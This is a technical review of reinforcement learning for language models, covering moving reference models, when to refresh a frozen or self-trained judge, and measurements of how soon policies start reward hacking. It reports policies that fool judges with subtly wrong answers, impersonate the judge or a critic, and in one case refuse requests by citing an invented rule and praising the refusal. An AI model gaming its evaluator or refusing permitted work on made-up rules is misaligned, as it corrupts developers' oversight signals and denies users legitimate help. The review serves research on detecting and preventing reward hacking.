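Prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL, keeps long runs from stalling by occasionally replacing the reference model with a hard copy of a recent policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, so that the policy barely changes. Each reset also restarts the optimiser's running statistics, so an improvement afterwards may not come from the new reference alone.

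*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference model to slow changes in the policy. The training rewards shorter reasoning, and a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Copying the policy into the reference at fixed intervals lets the answers get shorter over time while penalising sudden changes.

### EMA Policy Gradient

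The most detailed study of a soft-updated reference is Zhang and Ba's *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026). It replaces GRPO's fixed reference, which Zhang and Ba call the anchor, with an EMA of the policy, and it calculates the KL divergence with a new estimator.

#### How far the anchor lags

Let the lag δ be the policy's weights minus the anchor's. Three things change it at each step. The anchor's update leaves a fraction η of the old lag, the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the anchor, and the reward pushes the policy onwards. In a single direction, this gives

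δ ← (η − αβλ)δ + αg,

where α is the learning rate, β the strength of the KL penalty and g the push from the reward. The curvature λ measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to a change of weights in that direction. (It is an eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix.)

The lag settles if the factor η − αβλ lies between −1 and 1 in every direction. It can't exceed 1, so the condition depends on the largest curvature:

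αβλmax < 1 + η.

With η = 0.99, there are three ranges:

- **αβλmax up to 0.99:** The lag settles smoothly. At 0.5 the factor is 0.49, so a disturbance roughly halves with each step.
- **Between 0.99 and 1.99:** The lag oscillates as it settles. At 1.5 the factor is −0.51, so a disturbance changes sign each time it halves.
- **Above 1.99:** The oscillations grow. At 2.1 the factor is −1.11.

Instability here comes from a KL penalty that is too strong for the learning rate, and a moving anchor doesn't help with that. The same calculation for a fixed anchor gives a limit of 2, which is slightly looser. The limit may also matter little in practice. Zhang and Ba used a learning rate of one millionth and β = 0.001, so with plain gradient steps the largest curvature would have to be about two billion to cause instability. (They used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps, so the real threshold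 is different.)

The equation is more useful for showing that a moving anchor slows the policy without limiting how far it can go, as a fixed anchor does. Suppose αβλ = 0.01 and the reward pushes steadily in one direction. With a fixed anchor, the policy stops at the distance it would have covered in 100 steps without the penalty. With an EMA anchor at η = 0.99, the lag settles at the distance of 50 unpenalised steps, and the policy keeps moving at half its unpenalised speed. After 1,000 steps it has covered the distance of about 525 unpenalised steps, roughly five times as far as with the fixed anchor.

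This calculation, like Zhang and Ba's, treats g and λ as constant for a while, so it can't show whether the reward pushes the policy in a good direction or how that push changes as the policy moves.

#### Results, and which change produced them

In the mathematics experiments, Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 problems with known answers. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was 53.9 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for ordinary GRPO. The average over six benchmarks rose from 50.3 to 52.8 percent. Zhang and Ba attribute these gains to the anchor in their discussion of the results but credit both changes in their abstract, so it is unclear how much the anchor contributed in mathematics.

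The search experiments separate the effects of the two changes. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the full method raised accuracy from 29.7 to 45.8 percent.

The new estimator, top-k KL, accounts for most of that increase. GRPO usually estimates the divergence at each position from the one token the policy sampled. Top-k KL calculates it exactly for the k most likely tokens, 32 in the recommended setting, and samples one more token to represent the rest. It can take these tokens from the policy's predictions (reverse KL) or the anchor's (forward KL).

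| Version | HotpotQA | Average of seven datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| With EMA anchor | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| With EMA anchor and top-k reverse KL | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| With EMA anchor and top-k forward KL | 45.8% | 42.3% |

The anchor alone provided 4.8 of the 16.1 points gained on HotpotQA and 3.6 of the 11.1 points gained on average, or about 30 percent in both cases. The forward-KL run used half the learning rate of the others, but that probably doesn't explain its lead, since reverse KL did equally well at the full rate with an added term that keeps the policy's output varied. Zhang and Ba also found that the EMA anchor beat a fixed one when both used top-k KL, so the anchor's benefit doesn't depend on the old estimator.

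How the penalty is calculated can matter more than whether the anchor moves. WARP, an earlier method, also uses an EMA anchor but penalises divergence over the whole answer instead of token by token. It averaged 10.6 percent in the search experiments, far below ordinary GRPO.

Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99, which gives a half-life of 69 anchor updates. They update the anchor once every ten training iterations, so the half-life is about 690 iterations. A hard copy about every 2,000 iterations would give the same average age. Using the same η but updating the anchor every iteration would give a tenth of the lag.

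### A moving reference with an imperfect judge

In all these language-model experiments, the source of the reward or preference labels stayed the same while the reference moved. TR-DPO used a fixed set of preference pairs, and EMA Policy Gradient used questions with known answers. The results are decent evidence that a moving reference can help a policy learn from a fixed source of feedback. They don't show what happens when the source changes, because the reference only restrains the policy and doesn't grade its answers.

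Moving the reference could even make hacking easier if the judge is imperfect. Suppose the judge overrates confident summaries, and the policy now writes them on 90 percent of prompts, up from 10 percent. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on this behavior alone, is 1.76, so the penalty still discourages it. If the developer then copies the policy into the reference, the divergence falls to zero and the penalty disappears, but the judge still rewards the behavior.

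The most relevant experiment, however, is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write summaries with a learned reward model as the judge, and found that resetting the reference model led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

Their explanation is that hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer, such as a change in formatting, greatly changes its score. Resets seem to steer training towards flatter regions, where such peaks are rarer. Ackermann and colleagues got even better results by penalising large gradients directly, which suggests that flatness matters more than the resets.

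The proof supporting the link between flatness and accuracy assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose between discrete tokens. It also leaves out regions that are flat but inaccurate. A judge that overrates confident summaries regardless of topic or wording could create such a region, and resetting the reference model would not change the judge's scores there.

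## What carries over from a value target to a judge

Papers on judges already use terms from deep Q-learning. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* calls an updated judge a "moving target", and Stranges and Yang expect a self-judge to create "non-stationary targets". A judge resembles a target network because both supply the signal that trains another network, and a developer can freeze either. But their signals come from different sources, and training uses them differently, which affects how often a judge needs refreshing.

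### Matching the parts

| Part of deep Q-learning | What it does there | Nearest counterpart with a judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Picks the action with the highest Q-value | The language model that writes answers |
| Value network | Learns to predict future reward | The source of the next judge: the policy itself for a self-judge, or a judge in training |
| Target network | Supplies part of each training target | The judge version in use, which supplies the whole reward |
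| Environment reward | Enters every training target | Outside labels, if the developer buys any |

The benefit of holding a value target fixed carries over well to a judge. A self-judge has the same kind of coupling that causes trouble in Q-learning, because the same weights generate and score the answers. A separate judge is coupled to the policy through the data, since the policy determines which answers the judge learns from next. Holding the judge fixed breaks both links until the next refresh, so the policy optimises a fixed objective in the meantime.

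### The reward in every target

In the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), only the second term comes from the target network. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ is 0.9, so the true value is 10. If the target network's estimate is 30, the next target is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, and the one after is 26.2. If the online network fully fits its targets before each copy, the error falls from 20 to 2.4 after 20 copies. An initial estimate of 0 would likewise climb towards 10. The starting estimate stops mattering because the true reward enters every target and the discount shrinks whatever error remains.

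A judge's score has no such second ingredient. Let b be the amount by which a judge overrates some kind of answer. A simple model of one refresh is

b ← ρb + e,

where ρ is the fraction of the old bias that survives and e is any new bias. If ρ is below 1, the bias settles at e/(1 − ρ). With e = 0.1, that is 1 for ρ = 0.9 and about 0.14 for ρ = 0.3. If ρ is 1, the bias grows by 0.1 at every refresh and never settles.

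In the game above, the discount factor plays the role of ρ. With a judge, ρ depends on what the developer adds at the refresh. Accurate outside labels can make ρ small. A survey of robot learning, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), describes a learned simulator that judged a robot arm's attempts and rated 90 percent of the failed ones as similar to successes. Further training on failures confirmed by execution cut this to 33 percent. If the judge is just a copy of the policy, nothing makes ρ less than 1.

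Even correct labels may not be enough. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a reward model that is repeatedly retrained on the policy's latest answers. Those answers affect the policy's future rewards, but ordinary training optimizes only the current reward. The paper shows that retraining can then reinforce the errors that the policy exploits.

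In one simulation, the reward model learned from the true quality of recent outputs. The policy first moved towards the best output and then drifted away from it. This drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. A model that small presumably couldn't fix one error without creating another.

They also tried correcting for the policy's influence, using the change in scores between successive reward models. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the corrected version won 242 comparisons against ordinary retraining, lost 201 and tied 374. That advantage is small, and the test doesn't show whether retraining beat freezing because it didn't include a frozen reward model.

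### When the reward comes from the current model

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a training loop with no outside labels. They assume, as a simplification, that the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the current model gives it. In each round, the model trains on this reward with a KL penalty that keeps it near its previous version. The trained model then serves as both policy and judge in the next round.

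We can work out the exact update for a small case. If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. For a question with three possible answers, this gives:

| Round | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |

Accuracy on this question rises from 50 to 98 percent if A is correct and falls from 30 to 2 percent if B is correct. The update is the same either way because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The gap in log-probability between any two answers doubles every round, so ρ in the earlier model is 2.

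Fu and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this. It bounds how often the final model gives a low probability to *its own* most likely answer. The bound falls with the square root of the number of training examples per round, and the effect of low initial confidence fades exponentially over the rounds. What they call self-correction makes the model more confident without correcting its mistakes. In Q-learning, by contrast, the true reward gradually removes the initial error.

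This kind of sharpening can still help if the model's most likely answer is usually right. Fu and colleagues cite work in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

The predicted speed is also doubtful for long answers, because it depends on the lowest probability the model ever gives its top answer. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³. The bound then barely improves from round to round with any realistic amount of data.

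Most self-judges read an answer along with instructions for judging, instead of scoring it by its log-probability, and their verdict may differ from the policy's own preferences. So the theory describes an extreme case, in which the judge has no information that the policy doesn't already use when it answers.

### Why the interval has an upper limit

Once the value network matches its frozen regression targets, further steps change very little. For problems where full fitting converges, the analysis by Fellows and colleagues implies that a longer refresh interval can only help stability, though it slows learning.

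Training against a judge has no equivalent stopping point. The policy keeps moving towards higher scores, and some of the highest scores go to answers that the judge overrates. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't distinguish real improvements from exploits.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge rewards, and each policy step multiplies the odds of the flaw by 1.2. At the next refresh, the developer labels 500 of the policy's answers.

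| Steps since the last refresh | Answers with the flaw | Expected number among 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 20 | 3.7% | 18 |
| 40 | 60% | 298 |
| 60 | 98% | 491 |

After five steps, the labels contain about one example of the flaw, which is probably too few to teach the judge anything. After 20 steps, they contain 18, and the policy is still mostly intact. By step 40, most answers have the flaw. A good interval in this example is therefore around 20 steps. The growth rate is invented, and a developer would have to measure it for a real judge. Labelling the highest-scoring answers instead of a random sample might reveal the flaw sooner.

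The interval between judge updates has a lower limit because a short interval leaves too little evidence for a useful update, whereas in Q-learning a short interval can make the value estimates diverge.

A fixed judge also faces harder comparisons as the policy improves because, as *J-Zero* points out, a strong policy rarely writes an obviously bad answer.

Deep reinforcement learning has a problem similar to judge hacking, and target networks don't prevent it. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) compares DDPG's value estimates with the returns its policy earned on two simulated robots. The estimates were clearly too high, even though DDPG uses target networks. Because the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates, it tends to choose those that the value network overrates. Training on these estimates can then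 reinforce the bad actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues greatly reduced overestimation by training two value networks and using the lower of their estimates. The closest equivalent for a language model would be a second judge that makes different errors. Whether to add one is a separate decision from how often to refresh the judge.

### Which should learn faster

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, alongside a value network, the critic. Their theory seems to contradict the case for a lagging judge, because the critic is supposed to learn faster than the actor.

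In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis proved a convergence result for actors that learn on a slower timescale than their critics. The critic has to estimate the value of the current policy, and a slowly changing policy gives it time to adjust. If the step sizes at step k are aₖ for the actor and cₖ for the critic, the sum of (aₖ/cₖ)^d over all steps must be finite for some positive d. Step sizes of 1/k for the actor and 1/k^0.6 for the critic meet this condition, and they make the actor's step about 6 percent of the critic's after 1,000 steps and 0.4 percent after a million.

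*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) applied this theory to generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator trains on the discriminator's outputs, much as a policy trains on a judge's scores.

Heusel and colleagues proved that if the generator learns slowly enough relative to the discriminator, and some technical assumptions hold, training converges to a point where no small change to either network alone would improve it. With equal speeds, the theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large region around the solution. A generator that changes too fast keeps giving the discriminator new kinds of samples to learn before the generator can use what the discriminator has already learned.

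These results are compatible with the use of target networks because they concern a different pair of networks. A target network lags behind the value network it helps train, whereas the two-timescale rule makes the *policy* lag behind the value network. TD3, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, does both by using lagging copies to supply the value network's targets and updating the policy less often than the value network.

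A retrained judge is more like a critic or discriminator than a target network, because it has to evaluate what the policy currently produces. The two-timescale rule is therefore the better guide, and it suggests training the judge thoroughly at each refresh and then letting the policy move only a little before the next one. Under this rule, the number of steps between refreshes matters less than how far the policy moves. A self-judge is more like a target network in that both are copies of another network's weights.

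Learning faster helps an evaluator only if it has something reliable to learn from. In Konda and Tsitsiklis's algorithms, every critic update uses the true cost of each action, and a GAN's discriminator always has real images to learn from. But the co-trained judge in Sarr's toy world learned from the policy's outputs, so frequent updates gave it more chances to drift.

It is unclear how strictly a developer needs to follow the rule. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the rule on a simulated hopping robot, using a learned model of the environment that adapts to the policy. Scores collapsed to about 3.3 when the policy's learning rate was at least as high as the model's, and were consistently high only when the model learned much faster than the policy.

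*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) proves that an algorithm with a slow critic and a fast actor can also converge, and finds that it performed about as well as the usual arrangement of a fast critic and a slow actor. Heusel and colleagues warn that learning rates don't directly measure how much one network disturbs the other. Checking a judge's accuracy on the policy's latest answers is probably more informative than comparing learning rates.

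### Scores from different judge versions

A refresh can change the scale of the scores as well as their accuracy. GRPO removes some of these changes. Suppose the old judge gives four answers scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and consider three possible new judges:

| Judge | Scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| New scale | 30, 50, 70, 90 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
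| New spacing | 2, 4, 6, 16 | −0.93, −0.56, −0.19, 1.67 |
| New order | 2, 4, 8, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, 1.34, 0.45 |

The second judge multiplies every score by 10 and adds 10. This does the same to the group mean and multiplies the standard deviation by 10, so both changes cancel when the scores are normalised. The third judge changes only D's score, but this makes C's advantage negative, so training now makes C less likely. *SetGRPO* (2026) likewise distinguishes a common shift or positive rescaling, which leaves the normalised rewards unchanged, from changes specific to an answer, which may alter them.

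The cancellation has several limits:

- One judge version must score the whole group. If the old judge scores A and C while the second judge in the table scores B and D, the scores are 2, 50, 6 and 90. B then beats C, although both judges prefer C.
- The judge's score must be normalised before other rewards are added. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one reward in a sum can reverse the order of two answers.
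- The standard deviation must stay in the formula. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) drops it to avoid distortions. A shift would still cancel, but doubling the judge's scores would double the advantages.
- Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) notes that the cancellation is exact only without it.

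Normalisation can also amplify noise. If a new judge scores four answers 6.00, 6.00, 6.00 and 6.01, the last gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The 0.01-point difference, which could easily be noise, has as much influence as a large one.

Stored preference pairs are a bigger problem because they contain only the old judge's ordering. The old judge preferred D to C, so its pair has D as the chosen answer. If the new judge prefers C, DPO will keep training the policy towards D until someone relabels or discards the pair. Even a uniform shift in scores can matter if the choice of which pairs to create depends on a fixed threshold, as in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. With a threshold of 0.5, raising every score by 0.2 turns an answer that scored 0.4 from a rejected example into a chosen one.

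One precedent from deep reinforcement learning is *PEBBLE* (2021), which trains agents on human preferences and relabels all of their stored experience every time the reward model changes.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) take a stricter approach in a system that searches for better AI agents by editing their code. When a new evaluator replaces the old one, the system erases every record that depended on the old evaluator's scores. Keeping or rescaling the records, they argue, "would mix evidence from two utilities". The system keeps the agents' outputs and rescores them only when the search returns to them. Rescoring everything at each replacement can also be practical, because it takes at most about twice the total number of evaluations if that number doubles between replacements.

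Rescoring doesn't make progress curves comparable across refreshes. If the average score rises from 6 to 7 after a refresh, the policy may have improved, or the new judge may give higher scores for the same work. Iacob and colleagues compare scores across evaluators only where a fixed set of trusted labels supports the comparison. A developer who refreshes a judge needs such an anchor set to compare scores from before and after the refresh.

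### When the precedent applies

The precedent is a reasonable guide for a judge if:

- each refresh adds information from outside the loop, such as human preferences or test results, about the kinds of answers the policy now writes;
- the judge has enough capacity to learn from that information without forgetting what it knew;
- the policy moves only a short way between refreshes, so that it can't exploit an error on most prompts before the judge has a chance to correct it;
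- the developer rescores or discards stored data after each refresh.

Some robotics experiments come close to this. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a system called RLER, which refits a reward model on the policy's recent attempts between rounds of training. On two tasks with a real robot arm, two rounds raised success rates from 64 to 84 percent and from 60 to 86 percent. The final rates were 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with a fixed reward model. Success at a physical task is usually much easier to check than the quality of an essay, so the gain could be smaller for a language-model judge.

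When a self-judge receives no outside information, only the stability argument carries over from target networks. Freezing the judge gives the policy a steady objective between refreshes, but the success of target networks is no reason to expect the next copy to judge better than the current one.

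## How long a frozen judge stays useful

A frozen judge loses its usefulness only because the policy changes. Most judges accept some wrong answers from the start, and training makes the policy write more of these answers. The faster this happens, the sooner a developer needs to refresh the judge. Most measurements come from mathematics, where the judge's verdicts are easy to check.

### Measuring the onset of hacking

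Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A frozen judge received each problem and solution, but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. Each training step used eight solutions to each of eight problems. Wang tested 12 policy–judge pairs, using eight judges from several model families.

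For each pair, Wang set an acceptance threshold that let through 80 percent of the policy's correct answers before training. Let F be the share of wrong answers that pass this threshold, and F₀ its value before training. The fooled fraction is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

The value h is 0 at the start and reaches 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. Onset is the first step at which h is at least 0.3 in two consecutive five-step windows. For example, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 27 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 49 percent at onset.

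### Onset after 13 to 49 steps

The table shows seven of the 12 pairs. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The final fooled fraction is the average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Onset (steps) | Final fooled fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
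| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 |

Even at the latest onset, the policy had seen only about 400 of the 5,473 training problems, so refreshing the judge once per pass through the data would have been far too late.

AUC predicted how much the policy eventually fooled the judge better than it predicted how soon the fooling began. Over the 12 pairs, its rank correlation with the final fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Its correlation with onset was 0.51, but that interval included zero. Judge size predicted the final fooled fraction poorly across model families, since the fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, even with the same policy.

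A larger lead over the policy didn't reliably protect a judge either. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but its policy fooled it 2.6 times sooner. Twelve pairs are too few to separate the effects of a judge's accuracy and its lead.

The answers that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In 127 of the 220 that Wang examined, the first error was setting up the problem incorrectly, and in 54 it was an arithmetic slip. One answer was correct until its last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

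### What the policy learned in the meantime

No pair gained more than 0.04 in accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over runs. To check whether the judges had limited the gains, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy gained 0.054. The smaller one gained 0.022, which could be noise, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

The larger policy's gain also took time to appear. After 50 steps with a perfect reward, it had gained only 0.026, again within the noise. The average onset of hacking with each of its judges came by step 45, before even a perfect reward had produced a detectable improvement.

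The reward usually still helps after onset. In 33 of 42 runs, training accuracy peaked after onset. With the 1.5B policy and the 3B judge, onset came around step 22, but training accuracy, which started at 51 percent, kept rising and reached 74 percent around step 90.

Much of that rise was probably not new ability. Training answers were sampled at random, while the held-out test used the policy's most likely output. In the four pairs Wang checked at step 50, the policy's samples had mostly become more like the answers it was already most likely to give. This made the policy more consistent, which can be useful, but it hadn't clearly learned to solve more problems.

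The step counts themselves are unlikely to carry over to other projects, because both policies were small, there was only one task, the judges gave a verdict without reasoning, and there was no KL penalty to slow the policy down.

### Larger models and longer runs

An early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), trained policies on reward models of various sizes and used a still larger one as the ground truth. True reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Policies trained on larger reward models did better, and a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, which is what a developer adds when retraining a judge.

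In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with much stronger models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style maths with a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The judge could solve only 66.7 percent of the problems, so a frozen judge can help a policy surpass it before reward hacking lowers the policy's accuracy. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the policy's answers impersonated the judge or a critic.

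Restricting the judge to short verdicts without reasoning made hacking faster. Adding a critic that argued against each answer raised peak accuracy to 74.7 percent, and accuracy then stayed high for much longer. A developer may therefore be able to extend a judge's useful life without updating it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps on general instructions. Larger judges delayed hacking, but by the end the policies had badly hacked every judge that scored without reasoning, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

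When the judges reasoned first, the policies' scores kept rising with gpt-oss-120b, the larger model that Liu and colleagues used for the true labels. One policy had learned to get high scores from both the judge and gpt-oss-120b by refusing requests, citing an invented rule against them and praising its own refusal. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy scored about 90 percent against a baseline model in creative writing. A pilot run that relies on a stronger model for the true labels could completely miss the point at which a policy starts to exploit the judge.

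When reward hacking begins also depends on which of the judge's errors the policy discovers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases, such as a bonus for self-praise. They defined onset by a growing gap between biased and unbiased scores and frequent use of the rewarded feature. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and did not appear in two others. The policy tended to find a bias sooner if the feature was already more common in good answers, though six settings are weak evidence.

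A policy can finish a run without hacking the judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge adjusted to give accurate probabilities scored 25,600 answers per run, and the average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. That is about eight times the number of answers written by the latest onset of hacking in Wang's experiments. However, the ordinary judge in the comparison also undervalued correct answers, so something other than the calibration may have prevented hacking.

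### Choosing a first interval from a pilot run

Before the main run, a developer can measure when a frozen judge starts to fail by training the policy against it on problems with known answers. The developer uses those answers only to check, every few steps, how many wrong answers the judge accepts, and keeps them out of the reward.

The time to onset is a reasonable first guess at the refresh interval because the judge makes enough errors by then to retrain it on. The 3B judge, for example, accepts 49 percent of wrong answers at onset. If 70 percent of the policy's answers are wrong at that point, a random sample of 500 contains about 170 wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is probably enough for retraining.

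One pilot run isn't enough to set the refresh interval. In four runs with the same policy and Llama judge, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 after 26, 44, 45 and 45 steps. A 45-step interval would have been much too long for the first run, so the earliest of these times is a safer guide than the average.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how the onset of hacking varies between runs of the same recipe. They used 325 runs on coding problems where the policy could exploit loopholes in the tests, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. The median onset of five runs differed by about 23.5 percent, on average, from that of five other runs of the same recipe.

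The training recipe strongly affected when hacking began. Using more answers per problem or putting easy problems first could make it start earlier, so a pilot should match the main run's settings. The rate of hacking before training did not reliably predict onset. Deng and colleagues also fitted a simulator to ten runs of a smaller model, and its predictions of the larger model's median onset were off by 11.3 percent. It may therefore be possible to run pilots on a smaller model, but the same simulator may not work for a judge.

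Answer length is a poor substitute for trusted labels. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy trained for 150 steps against a lenient verifier ended with a reported reward of 0.94, but its true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67 while its answers stayed an ordinary length. With an exact verifier, the true reward rose to 0.87.

A pilot of this kind measures only how long the first judge lasts. After a refresh, a different policy faces a judge with different errors, so the developer has to repeat the measurement. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports that when the evaluator changed in a coding task, the policy shifted to exploiting whichever flaws still earned a reward.

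### Whether the new judge rejects the old errors

Refreshing a judge at the right time achieves little if the new judge accepts the same wrong answers. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* provides the most direct evidence. In its main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own answers to GSM8K problems and trained on the resulting preference pairs. Zhou limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The model's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

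Zhou also scored the answers with a frozen copy of the starting model, to separate changes in the answers from changes in the judge. After one round of training, at most 96 gradient steps, the frozen copy accepted 89 percent of wrong answers, up from 65 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy didn't grow.

That gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At 20 percent accuracy, the limit is 80 points, and the observed gap was about 74. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was 84 percent and the gap was only 9 points. An outdated judge is therefore less dangerous on tasks the policy already does well.

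Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in training. The figures below come from one of three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training | Correct answers accepted, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
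| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1% | 1% | 97% |

Llama accepted far fewer wrong answers than the training judge, but it also rejected about a third of the correct ones, so it was hardly better at telling them apart. The 14B model was only slightly better.

The best replacement by far was the original 4B model, made to solve each problem itself and accept an answer only if it matched its own. Even when the judge could see the answer, it accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers if it had to write down its own solution first. It still accepted 72 percent when it was just told to recompute the solution.

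When the solve-first procedure was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds. But the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so preventing reward hacking was not enough for the policy to learn.

Errors don't always transfer so widely. Wang used a 3B Llama judge to rescore wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges gave fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. Switching model families may therefore work better against a weak judge's errors than against a strong one's.

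Before a refresh, a developer can test the candidate judge on a mix of recent correct answers and recent wrong answers that the old judge accepted. A newer judge that can't tell them apart won't help. Having the judge solve each problem before grading answers is a good option only if it can solve the problems. When Zhou used judges to choose the best of 16 programs, solving first reduced an 8B judge's gap between approval and true success from 38 to 23 points, but increased a 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64. The procedure also needs answers that can be compared reliably, which rules out most essays and open-ended advice. For those, the developer would probably need people to label the answers that the old judge wrongly accepted.

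## Two experiments that set a frozen judge against a periodically updated one

Refreshing a judge takes extra work, so it should at least beat keeping the judge frozen. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by running the same training with a frozen judge and with a periodically updated one. Sarr used the toy world of 4,096 sequences, and *J-Zero* used language models that write their own training tasks. The refreshed judge did better in both, but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the schedule itself.

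### A toy world with exact scores

Sarr's policy and judge are small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. Sarr first trained the judge to agree partly with the sequences' true quality, then withheld those values. Because there are few possible outputs, Sarr could calculate the expected true quality of the policy's outputs and the judge's rank correlation with true quality over all of them, without sampling noise.

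In an earlier post, *The Path Forward*, Sarr had proposed several ways to keep a judge and a policy from leading each other astray. They included updating the judge more slowly than the policy, averaging several judges and occasionally resetting the judge. The toy experiment tried all three, along with corrections based on true quality:

| Judge | Mean true quality | Rank correlation with true quality |
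| --- | --- | --- |
| Updated after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Updated every 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Updated every 10, with a small labelled correction | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Reset towards its starting state at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Corrected throughout with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

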